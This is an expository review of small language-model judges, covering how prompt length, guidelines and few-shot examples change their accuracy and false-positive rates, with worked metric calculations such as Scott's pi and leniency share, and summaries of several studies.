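# Short and Long Prompts for Small Language Model Judges, and How Prompts Change Their False Positives

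## What a small judge does and how its errors are counted

A language model judge consists of a language model and a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives with each case. It gives a verdict on a text that another model wrote. A hospital might use one model to pull diagnoses out of reports and a judge to check each diagnosis against a doctor's. A research group might use a judge to mark thousands of exam answers overnight. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They found that GPT-4, then the strongest model, agreed with human voters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other.

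Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four research conferences in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46 percent did, while 43 percent used human evaluation. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human judgments. These counts include judges of every size.

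A small model, here, has roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested sixteen judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and listed the reasons for wanting them. A small model runs on a single graphics card, so private texts never leave the building. It can answer faster, and nobody changes its version without notice, as can happen with a commercial service. The largest reason is probably money. For a judge that someone pays for by the token (a token is a word or a piece of one), they write the cost of N verdicts as

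cost = N × (α × prompt tokens + β × output tokens)

where α and β are the prices of one token read and one token written. The prompt sits inside the bracket, so its length counts again for every case. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to their judge's prompt, each call became four times as expensive.

### The forms the task takes

In the simplest setup, the judge sees a question, a trusted reference answer and the answer to mark, and replies "correct" or "incorrect". Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions this way. In a similar task, the judge sees no question and decides only whether two phrases mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Swapping the two phrases should not change the verdict.

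A judge can also rate a text on a scale, such as a summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, usually without a reference. Or it can choose the better of two answers, though the order of the answers is known to affect which one it can choose. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1 in 24 percent.

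A judge that is good at one form of judging may not be good at another. Laddha and colleagues tested sixteen judges, and Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, was the most accurate at marking answers correct or incorrect, at 89.6 percent. When the same judges rated conversations from 1 to 5, Phi-4 came ninth. The rest of this section covers yes-or-no verdicts, whose errors are the simplest to count. A threshold can turn ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, for example by treating a 4 or a 5 as a pass.

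### The parts of a judge prompt

Besides the case itself, a judge prompt has up to four parts. The question states what to decide. Guidelines are written rules about what counts as correct or equivalent. Few-shot examples are solved cases placed before the case to judge; a prompt without them is zero-shot. The answer format sets the form of the reply so that a program can read it.

Suppose a hotel has a model that turns guests' complaints into short fault notes, and wants a judge to compare them with a technician's notes. A short prompt, with its case, could be:

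```
Do these two fault descriptions name the same fault?
Answer only "yes" or "no".

First: tap dripping, room 12
Second: leaking faucet in the bathroom
```

A long prompt for the same job could be:

```
Task: You will see two descriptions of a fault in a hotel room.
A technician wrote the first and a language model wrote the second.
Decide whether they name the same fault.
```

Guidelines:
1. Ignore differences in wording, spelling and word order.
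2. The broken part and the defect must both match.
3. Accept extra detail unless it contradicts the technician.
4. If the second description leaves out the room number, answer "no".

Examples:
First: radiator cold, room 7
Second: heating in room 7 does not warm up
Verdict: yes

First: window will not close, room 3
Second: window in room 3 will not open
Verdict: no

Answer format: Reply with one word, "yes" or "no", and nothing else.

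First: tap dripping, room 12
Second: leaking faucet in the bathroom
```

Without the case, the short prompt has 14 words and the long one about 115. The tasks also differ slightly. In the long prompt, rules 1 to 3 state what most readers would assume, but rule 4 adds a new standard, under which the right verdict on the dripping tap is "no". With the short prompt, "yes" would be a reasonable verdict. So when a long prompt changes a judge's verdicts, the judge may have read the case more carefully, or it may be applying a different rule.

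Published prompts vary just as much. The four that Thakur and colleagues compared range from about 45 to 301 tokens. The shorter two contain a question and an answer format, and the longer two add guidelines. The "examples" in the longest prompt illustrate its rules (the answer "December" is too vague if the reference is "December 20"). They are not solved cases, so this report still counts the prompt as zero-shot.

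Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) went further in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Their long prompt for marking exam answers has a list of principles, five numbered steps, fourteen solved cases and a closing reminder of the task. One step has the judge check the reasoning as well as the final answer, which is a rule-4 kind of change.

### Counting the errors

To count a judge's errors, researchers first have to determine which outputs are correct. Thakur and colleagues used human markers, and Laddha and colleagues used a program that compares final answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted the majority verdict wherever at least 90 percent of their 60 judge designs agreed, and decided the other cases by hand. This takes less work than marking every output by hand, but an error that nearly all the judges share is then counted as correct.

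Each verdict then falls into one of four boxes. "Positive" means only that the judge accepted the output.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Judge rejects** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates come out of the table:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts.
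- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted outputs that are correct.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all verdicts. When people supply the truth, this is the same number as percent agreement.

Some replies from very small judges contain no readable verdict. Laddha and colleagues limited Llama-3.2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to ten output tokens, and it gave no usable verdict in about 6 percent of cases. Such replies lower accuracy but belong in none of the four boxes, so a study has to state how it treats them.

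Now take 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong, and two judges that make 12 errors each.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 58 | 50 |
| False negatives | 2 | 10 |
| False positives | 10 | 2 |
| True negatives | 30 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 3% | 17% |
| Precision | 85% | 96% |

The two judges are equally accurate, but Judge A accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and gives the model under test a score of 68, while Judge B gives it 52. The true score is 60. Judge B is much better for keeping wrong diagnoses out of a database. Judge A may be better if a person rechecks everything the judge accepts, because it rejects very few correct answers.

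In tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each made 133 errors in 3,600 verdicts, an accuracy of 96.3 percent. But about 78 of Haiku's errors were false positives, compared with about 105 of Sonnet's.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Percent agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most of the answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, it agrees with the human markers 90 percent of the time, but its false positive rate is 100 percent.

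Chance-corrected measures are meant to catch this. They compare the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two markers would reach by chance, p_e, if each handed out verdicts at random but kept to a fixed share of acceptances. Scott's pi is

π = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = q² + (1 − q)²

where q is the average of two shares: the share of answers that the judge accepts and the share that people accept. A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the judge that accepts everything, q is (1.00 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.95 and p_e is 0.905. Pi is then (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

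The correction matters for less absurd judges too. Take a judge with five false positives and five false negatives in 100 answers, so that agreement is 90 percent. If half of the answers are correct, p_e is 0.50 and pi is 0.80. If 90 are correct, p_e is 0.82 and pi drops to 0.44. That lower figure is fair, because the judge has now accepted five of only ten wrong answers. (How the share of correct answers distorts a score when a judge moves from a test to real data is a subject for later.)

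Cohen's kappa, the better-known measure, has the same outer formula but a different p_e. If the judge accepts a share a and people accept a share h, kappa sets p_e = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h). Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa calculates p_e from each marker's separate acceptance rate, and so doesn't fully penalize a judge for accepting too much, a fault that a test should expose. The two measures are often close in practice. For example, the judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of exactly 0. One appendix of Thakur and colleagues' paper gives kappa's p_e under the name of Scott's pi, which could mislead anyone recomputing the results.

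Their data show that the two kinds of score can differ widely. Llama-3 8B, a judge with 8 billion parameters, agreed with people well over 80 percent of the time, but its pi was only 0.59. Averaged over the nine models it judged, it accepted 83 percent of the answers, while people accepted about 70 percent. It must therefore have accepted more than two in five of the answers that people rejected.

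Pi does not show which way a judge errs. Judge A and Judge B make opposite errors, yet their pi values are 0.74 and 0.76.

### Leniency share and false positive rate

For the direction of error, Vaugrante and Hagendorff report what they call leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false positives:

leniency share = FP / (FP + FN)

Judge A has a leniency share of 10 / 12, or 83 percent, and Judge B has one of 17 percent. The leniency share and the false positive rate have different denominators. The false positive rate divides by the number of wrong outputs, which is fixed for a given test set. The leniency share divides by the number of errors the judge makes, so it can fall simply because the judge rejects more correct answers.

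In tests, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted as many wrong answers with the long prompt as with the minimal one, even though its leniency share, the percentage of its errors that were false positives, fell by more than 40 points. With the minimal prompt it made 31 errors, 71.0 percent of them false positives. With the long prompt it made 78 errors, 28.2 percent of them false positives. Both work out to 22 false positives, so its false positive rate did not change. Its leniency share fell because it rejected 56 correct answers with the long prompt, up from 9 with the minimal one.

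The share is also unstable when errors are few. On one subset of the same test, DeepSeek V4 Pro made only one error with the minimal prompt, and because that error was lenient, its leniency share was 100 percent.

The leniency share is more informative when there are many errors to pool. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has finished its task, found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection across all judges, a leniency share of about 75 percent. For the strongest judges, the ratio was nearer two to one. *OSReward* also plots each judge by two figures, the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects. This is safer than using any single number because neither figure can hide a change in the other.

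Thakur and colleagues use "leniency" in another sense. They model a judge that either applies the rules properly or guesses, and they estimate the probability that it marks an answer "correct" when it guesses. This estimate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. It resembles the leniency share, but because it uses rates instead of counts, adding more correct answers to the test set does not by itself change it. The estimate for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.82, where an even-handed judge would score 0.5.

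## The case for keeping a small judge's prompt short

The argument for a short prompt is that a small model has already learned a working sense of "same" and "correct" from training text full of people putting the same thing in different words. If that sense is roughly right, a page of guidelines adds little, and each extra rule gives a weak model something more to misread or misapply. If this argument is right, longer prompts should make weak judges worse, while strong judges, which can handle the extra text, should hold steady or improve.

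The best evidence that a short prompt is usable with small judges comes from Laddha and colleagues. For quick verdicts, their prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer and reply with one word. Without any training specifically for judging, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, judged 88.2 percent of the answers correctly, and Qwen3 1.7B judged 84.1 percent correctly. Accuracy varied with the type of question, though. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 95.9 percent of math answers but only 58.7 percent of answers to general reasoning questions, which call for common sense rather than matching a number.

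Laddha and colleagues also found that adding a few sentences of instruction to give partial credit and forgive errors cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B from 86.8 to 76.6 percent, but changed that of Qwen3 14B by only 0.1 points. This tested the instruction's content rather than its length, since a judge that obeyed the laxer standard should have scored worse. They tried six such instructions in all. Phi-4-mini lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points with every one. Qwen3 4B, which is nearly the same size, gained between 0.8 and 2.2, so the extra sentences didn't distract it.

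### The trivia experiment of 2024

The main controlled test of prompt length, by Thakur and colleagues, is now dated because all of its judges are from 2023 and 2024. Nine models answered the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Six were versions of Llama-2, two were versions of Mistral 7B and one was GPT-4 Turbo. Thirteen judges then marked the 3,600 answers. Eleven were language models, from Gemma 2B up to models of 70 billion parameters and GPT-4 Turbo, and the other two were simple programs that searched each answer for the reference text.

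The human verdicts were unusually reliable. In a separate check, three people marked 1,200 answers, half from Llama-2 7B and half from Llama-3.1 70B. On average, each agreed with the majority 98.5 percent of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. One person per answer was therefore enough for the 3,600 answers in the main test, and when a judge model disagreed with the human verdict, the model was nearly always wrong.

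The language models worked with four prompts:

- The 45-token prompt asks the judge to review the question and the references and then evaluate the response.
- The 58-token prompt also states the aim, which is to determine whether the response is correct.
- The 245-token prompt adds four rules. One requires the answer to contain all the information in the reference, and another rules out any match that takes outside knowledge to see.
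- The 301-token prompt has three rules, each with a short illustration.

As the instructions grew, agreement with people rose only slightly for GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, and fell for the other judges. Thakur and colleagues plot the scores for each prompt without listing them, but the prompt they print for their main results is the 58-token one, so those results show how each judge did with a short prompt. The three strong judges had a pi of 0.87 or 0.88. Llama-3.1 8B had 0.77, Llama-2 13B 0.74, Mistral 7B 0.66, Llama-3 8B 0.59, Llama-2 7B 0.47 and Gemma 2B 0.26.

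The judges that gained from a more detailed prompt were the strong ones, and not every large model was strong. Llama-2 70B has as many parameters as the two best Llama judges, but its pi was only 0.69 and it did not gain from detail. Most small models were weak judges in 2024, but some newer ones may well be strong. Strong judges, at least, still behave as they did then. Ten recent reasoning models tested by Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged 96.6 percent accuracy with a minimal prompt, 96.8 percent with a short one and 96.0 percent with a long one.

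The most telling result in the experiment comes from the 301-token prompt. It repeats the human markers' guidelines almost word for word, yet the weaker judges agreed less with the markers when they were given it. The drop is therefore unlikely to be explained by the long prompt containing rules that the markers didn't follow.

The experiment does not separate length from content, because it tested neither 300 tokens of harmless filler nor the same three rules in 80 tokens. Both long prompts also contradict themselves. The 245-token prompt instructs the judge to evaluate "True" or "False", then requires "correct" or "incorrect". The 301-token prompt requires a single word, then offers "maybe correct" and "maybe incorrect" for doubtful cases. A strong model can probably handle these contradictions. If a weak one can't, the solution may be better long prompts rather than shorter ones.

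The experiment also measures only agreement. Thakur and colleagues don't report false positives for each prompt, and pi alone doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives increased. If anything, the rule that an answer must contain everything in the reference would make a judge more likely to reject answers.

A side experiment by Thakur and colleagues gives some support to the idea that small judges process prompts incompletely. They put the reference answers in three different orders and changed nothing else. The larger judges mostly kept their verdicts, while the smaller ones, apart from Mistral 7B, changed theirs more often. Judges were more likely to accept an answer when the matching reference appeared early in the list. For a question about what Aberdeen is known as, Llama-2 7B accepted the answer "Granite City" with the references in one order and rejected it in another,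 though "Granite City" was on the list both times.

### Eighty prompts for seven judges

A better way to find the harmful part of a prompt is to switch its parts on and off. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tested 80 prompts this way. Each prompt combined one of five answer formats with four on-off choices, such as whether to include an example and whether to ask for an explanation before the verdict. The judges were seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Three had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the rest were much larger. The judges picked the better of two chatbot replies, and a human voter's choice counted as the correct answer.

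Salinas and colleagues tested seven models and 80 prompts with different temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), judging each pair in one order or both, for a total of 4,480 combinations. They ran each combination on 400 instructions and looked at which choices were most common among the best 100, separately for models below and above 10 billion parameters. Including an example helped the large models but not the small ones, which they thought were confused by the extra information. The answer format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and small models were more sensitive to it. When they ranked the 80 prompts for each model, different groups of prompts worked best for small and large models.

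Because each choice appears in combination with all the others, the effect of an example can be separated from the effects of other choices, such as an elaborate answer format. This is clearly better than comparing four finished prompts, but it still doesn't isolate length, since an example adds both tokens and information. Counting appearances in the top 100 also shows only the direction of an effect, not its size. The results don't measure false positives, because a judge that picks the better of two replies never accepts or rejects one outright.

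Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer to the user's question, also lowered performance. This is consistent with keeping prompts simple, though these requests add more to the judge's output than to its prompt.

The same study weakens the claim that small models can already judge quality well enough to be useful on every task. The best judge that Salinas and colleagues found below 10 billion parameters agreed with people on 45 percent of new cases. Random choice gives 33 percent, because ties count as a third outcome, and always picking the longer reply gives 42 percent. Small models seem much less reliable at judging which reply is better than at judging whether an answer is correct, so there is less benefit in keeping the prompt short to avoid disturbing their judgment when they compare replies.

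### A definition of truth that lowered agreement

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had three models judge Mistral 7B's answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer with popular misconceptions. The judges were Mistral 7B itself, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B, and all of them saw a reference answer. Three graduate students also marked each answer, and their majority verdict was treated as correct.

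The main prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A "detailed" prompt added three sentences to specify that a true answer describes the literal truth about the real world and that an answer true only within a belief system counts as false. An "open" prompt dropped the request for an explanation. A "close" prompt added the word "only" to the open prompt before each of the two permitted verdicts. The table gives each judge's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa.

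| Prompt | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (verdict and explanation) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Detailed (main plus a definition of truth) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Open (verdict without explanation) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Close (open plus "only") | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Badshah and Sajjad mostly compare the last three prompts, but the detailed prompt also asks for an explanation, which the open and close prompts do not. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the definition. The smallest judge had the largest drop, 0.16, or roughly 21 disagreements with people instead of 13. But Llama-3.1 70B also dropped by 0.11, so using a large model did not prevent the drop here.

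These gaps are uncertain because they come from 100 answers. Adding the word "only" changed GPT-3.5's result by 0.11, as much as the whole definition changed Llama-3.1 70B's. The definition also changed the task. The students were told to check whether an answer addressed the question and matched the reference, while the detailed prompt pointed the judges toward real-world truth, so a judge that followed it faithfully could agree with the students less. The drop is good evidence that added guidance can hurt, but it does little to show that the length of the guidance was the cause.

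The paper does not report false positives, but for the majority vote of the three judges, one can calculate them from the kappas and the shares of answers accepted. The students rejected 40 of the 100 answers. With the main prompt, the majority accepted 4 of those 40, and adding the definition raised that to 7. The majority accepted 6 with the close prompt and 12 with the open prompt, which was the shortest of the four.

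### Worked examples and false positives

False positives are easiest to see in *LLM-SQL-Solver*, a 2023 study in which Zhao, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o whether two queries in SQL, the standard database query language, are equivalent. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same results on every possible database. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so GPT-3.5 serves here as an example of a weaker judge, not strictly a small one.

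Zhao and colleagues scored the 232 equivalent query pairs separately from the 180 non-equivalent ones, so the false positive rate is 100 percent minus the accuracy on the non-equivalent pairs (assuming every reply contained a verdict). They used two sets of instructions. One told the judge to reason step by step. The other, "Miniature & Mull", told it to run both queries on a tiny made-up database and then change the data to look for a case where the results differ. They tested each set both without examples and with the same five solved pairs.

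| Judge and instructions | Equivalent pairs accepted, 0 → 5 examples | Non-equivalent pairs accepted, 0 → 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 53% → 52% | 37% → 54% |
| GPT-3.5, Miniature & Mull | 85% → 87% | 33% → 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 81% → 83% | 15% → 17% |
| GPT-4o, Miniature & Mull | 84% → 89% | 14% → 15% |

The five examples led GPT-3.5 to accept about 30 more non-equivalent pairs with the step-by-step instructions and about 36 more with Miniature & Mull, while it recognized almost no additional equivalent pairs. GPT-4o hardly changed. This pattern fits the case for short prompts, and false positives are the errors that matter most when a judge is used to protect a database.

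Longer instructions can help, however. Miniature & Mull gives the judge a more elaborate procedure than "think step by step", and it raised GPT-3.5's acceptance of equivalent pairs by 32 points while slightly lowering its false positive rate. It helped the weaker judge far more than the stronger one. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that added text mainly distracts.

The study separates the effect of examples from that of guidelines, because it added and removed the examples while keeping the instructions the same. But every run with examples used the same five, three of them equivalent pairs, so the results can't show whether the harm came from the examples' length, choice or verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a design better suited to that question, which uses five different sets of examples, tests one and four examples per prompt, and varies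 the balance of verdicts. According to its title, the resulting bias is directional rather than symmetric.

Zhao and colleagues found no harm from examples on a looser question, whether two queries would serve the user's purpose equally well. On 70 pairs with human verdicts, five examples raised GPT-3.5's agreement with people from 72.9 to 74.3 percent (one pair) and GPT-4o's from 68.6 to 78.6 percent (seven pairs).

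### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer results don't support the worry that examples make judges worse. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) compared prompts with 0, 5, 10 and 20 examples, mainly to choose a judge for another experiment. With 20 examples instead of none, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.412 to 0.443 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.487 to 0.515. Both are cheap models of unpublished size. The larger GPT-4o gained slightly more, from 0.483 to 0.523. Twenty examples make a long prompt, so if length alone made judges worse, the scores should have fallen. It is unclear from the scores which kind of error became rarer.

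*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how often judges known to be small preferred their own replies to another model's, with and without examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1 8B preferred its own reply to Qwen2.5 7B's in 54.0 percent of cases without examples and 53.2 percent with them. Qwen2.5 7B preferred its own reply to Llama-3.1 8B's in 59.7 percent of cases without examples and 60.6 percent with them. The largest shift for either judge was 4 points. These figures measure the overall shift in verdicts, not their accuracy, and many individual verdicts could have flipped in opposite directions without changing the totals.

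Examples and guidelines may also need to be assessed separately. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) summarizes work by Huynh and colleagues on marking essays and checking whether replies follow instructions. In that work, representative examples and added context tended to bring judges' assessments closer to people's, while more complex marking criteria tended to move them further away.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) is the broadest newer test that favors simple prompts. Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and five prompts, and had the models judge 534 items in eight sets. Most of the sets concern harmful or unwanted output, but one has 50 pairs of short statements, some similar in meaning and some not. One person supplied all the correct verdicts. The prompts included a basic question, detailed criteria, a chain-of-thought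 prompt that guides the judge's reasoning, and a prompt that has the judge reassess itself.

Models with 32 billion or more parameters scored highest with the more complex prompts, especially chain-of-thought. Smaller open models generally did better with the basic question or the detailed criteria. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that most smaller models cannot use additional guidance such as examples of the judging process. However, Qwen2.5 14B did best with chain-of-thought, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, did better with the simpler prompts.

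The conclusion rests on few small judges, although the study started with 37 models. Seven dropped out because they could not produce a readable answer format, and 18 more because they scored too low, ran too slowly or had filters that blocked the material. Of the twelve that took the full test, only four were open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Neither the basic question nor the detailed criteria performed clearly better, so written criteria did no consistent harm. Problems began with the prompts that also steered the judge's reasoning. The prompts differ in content as well as length, and the results are reported as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of actual positives found. F1 combines both kinds of error, so it does not show the false positive rate.

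F1 may also understate one drawback of the longer prompts. For the paired statements, every prompt asked for a verdict of "similar" or "not_similar", but GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral-NeMo 12B sometimes replied "somewhat_similar" when given the detailed criteria or the chain-of-thought prompt. Biskupski and Kleber weight their averages by the number of usable replies, so an invented third verdict probably does little to lower a judge's score, but anyone running the judge would still have to decide how to handle it.

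## The case for guidelines and examples

The opposite view is that a judge needs guidelines and examples because it cannot apply a standard that nobody has given it. A small model won't learn from its training text that one particular hotel wants a "no" whenever the room number is missing, because such standards are local and often a bit arbitrary. Guidelines state these standards, and examples clarify what the guidelines leave open, such as how much extra detail is acceptable.

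If the judge's default standard is laxer than the user's, the difference produces false positives. Guidance should therefore help most where the right verdict depends on a convention, and least where the judge has to work something out, because a judge told to check a sum still has to calculate it correctly.

### Three small judges, with and without help

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a set of paired replies with a known winner. It has four parts: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The plain prompt gave them the user's instruction and the two replies, and Jayarao and colleagues then tried several additions separately:

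- three, five or seven solved pairs
- a short rubric (a set of guidelines) for that part of the test
- a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far stronger model
- Qwen 3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict

The table shows how many percentage points each addition was worth, as a plain average over the four parts.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Compute at 4B |
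|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the plain prompt | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1× |
| Seven examples | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 | 8.2× |
| Rubric | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | −1.3 | +3.2 | +6.2 | 1.4× |
| Thinking | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.5 | 1.8× |

Seven examples helped all three judges, even the smallest, by about the same amount. This seems to conflict with the finding of Salinas and colleagues that an example helps large judges but not small ones. The examples used a lot of compute, though. Thinking gave more than twice the gain for less than twice the compute (2.2 times at 0.6B). Examples need so much compute here because each one contains an instruction and two complete replies, which makes it about as long as the case being judged. For a judge that compares short phrases, an example takes up a line or two and would add much less compute.

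Unlike examples, rubrics and reference answers helped larger judges more. The 0.6B judge barely improved with the rubric and did slightly worse with a reference answer. This partly supports the case for short prompts, since written guidance seems to help only when the model can use it.

The safety results are the best evidence for guidelines. The rubric raised the 4B judge from 84.2 to 95.3 percent and the 1.7B judge from 71.6 to 84.5 percent, while thinking brought them only to 87.7 and 71.7 percent. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety being a matter of policy. A model can't work out someone else's policy by thinking harder. Their rubric defines a proper refusal, penalizes hedging, and covers the mistake of refusing a harmless request.

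On the reasoning part, by contrast, thinking helped much more than the rubric. The rubric raised the 4B judge's score from 77.1 to 78.5 percent, while thinking raised it to 96.1. The 1.7B judge lost 2.4 points with the rubric and gained 21 with thinking. So guidance helped with conventions but did little for problems that required reasoning, as the argument implies.

For the 0.6B model, however, the safety rubric lowered accuracy from 47.8 to 44.0 percent, where random guessing would give 50. Seven examples raised it to 58.0 percent. Examples were evidently easier than rules for this model, the weakest judge, to use.

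Each of these rubrics matched one part of the test, an advantage that a real rubric may lack. The main results also leave out using a rubric and thinking together. The judges chose between two replies, so the study has no false positive rate.

### How little guidance can be enough

A single sentence of guidance can make a judge more accurate. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate four replies to each query from 1 to 10, and counted a case as correct only if the best reply alone got the highest rating. The standard prompt asks the judge to consider general qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. Lail added one sentence suited to the type of query, and settled on the wording before running any experiments. Accuracy rose from 71.7 to 74.7 percent, and cost rose by about 5 percent.

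The margins of error on those two figures overlap, but the gain largely held up when Lail averaged eight ratings per reply, at 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.3 for the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini. Math queries gained most, 12 points with single ratings. Rules could still be unhelpful for math in general, because the standard prompt had been asking the judge to weigh creativity in a math answer, and the new sentence directed it to valid steps and a correct result instead. None of these models is known to be small, and Lail did not try the added sentence on the smallest of them, GPT-5.4 nano.

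An older result with a small judge is evidence against guidelines. *Little Giants* (Kotonya, Krishnasamy and colleagues, 2023) used Orca Mini v3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to rate summaries of news articles in a competition. When the prompt simply asked for a rating of each summary from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, Kendall's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.321, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was lower, at 0.284, with a prompt based on the human annotators' instructions.

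Kotonya and colleagues concluded that simpler prompts are enough, although they had expected the detailed prompt to do better. They still thought detail might help when the quality being judged is ambiguous to the model. "Fluency" and "relevance" are ordinary words, so the detailed instructions may have added little.

The gap between the two prompts is also small compared with the effect of the rating scale, and the prompts used different scales. With the simple prompt and a scale of 0 to 100, the correlation was 0.31 when the judge could score in steps of ten and −0.02 when it could score in steps of five. A judge this sensitive to its answer format is poorly suited to measuring how much guidelines help.

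### Choosing examples and optimizing prompts

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known early test of examples. They put three solved comparisons in the prompt, one for each possible verdict (first reply better, second better, tie). With these examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 77.5 percent of cases when the order of the two replies was swapped, up from 65.0 percent without them. Its agreement with people stayed about the same.

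A judge can be consistent without judging well, since one that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent. GPT-4 had also written the verdicts in the examples itself, so they were unlikely to teach it a human standard that it lacked. GPT-3.5 became more consistent with examples too, but its bias shifted from the first reply to the second. Without examples, it favored the first reply in 50.0 percent of cases and the second in 1.2 percent. With them, it favored the first in 16.2 percent and the second in 28.7 percent.

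Better examples might help more, such as the solved cases most similar to each new case. Lail partly tested this. Placing one good reply and its score before the case raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7 to 72.4 percent, whether the reply came from the same category of query or a different one. A bad reply with its score raised accuracy to 73.8 percent. When Lail averaged eight ratings, the benefit almost disappeared.

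Lail takes this to mean that an example mainly anchors the rating scale. But the categories were as broad as "factuality", and the examples were chosen at random within them, so the test is weak evidence about closely matched examples. A near miss of the same kind might help a judge compare short phrases more than a random pair would, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested on small judges.

Automatic prompt optimization uses software to try many instructions and sets of examples and keep whichever score best. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, used an optimizer called MIPROv2 to write few-shot prompts for judges that scored answers on six qualities. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and counts large differences on the scale more heavily than small ones. GPT-4o's alpha fell from 0.196 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.010 with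 the optimized one, and GPT-5.2-chat's fell from 0.205 to 0.047. The data came from only 97 questions, which may have been too few for the optimizer to learn anything general.

Those are large models. The nearest evidence for a small judge comes from Kotonya and colleagues, who had another language model write instructions for their 7B judge. The best of these prompts scored 0.283, against 0.321 for the best handwritten one, and they had to discard some generated prompts because the numbering was wrong. The writing model didn't learn from the scores, so this wasn't full optimization. Still, neither result gives much reason to expect a program to find a good long prompt for a small judge.

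### Splitting the standard into questions

A user can give a small judge a detailed standard without one long prompt by turning the standard into a checklist of short yes-or-no questions, which the judge answers one at a time.

Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) arrived at this in *RocketEval* by asking why small judges do badly on open-ended replies. Qwen2 1.5B agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preferences in 36.4 percent of cases when it wrote its own analysis first. When GPT-4o supplied the analysis, agreement rose to 58.2 percent, close to GPT-4o's own 60.7 percent. So the small judge could turn a good analysis into a reasonable score, but couldn't produce the analysis itself.

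Qwen2 1.5B also gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the yes-or-no questions when asked each one three times. Its answers depended on earlier answers in the conversation, and more so as the list of questions grew. This is why Wei and colleagues ask each question separately.

Their method has three steps. GPT-4o reads the user's query and writes five to ten questions about what a good reply must contain. The small judge then answers each question for each reply. Because it is so unsure of itself, the method uses its probabilities instead of its bare answer:

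score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

In the simplest version, the reply's final score is the average over all questions.

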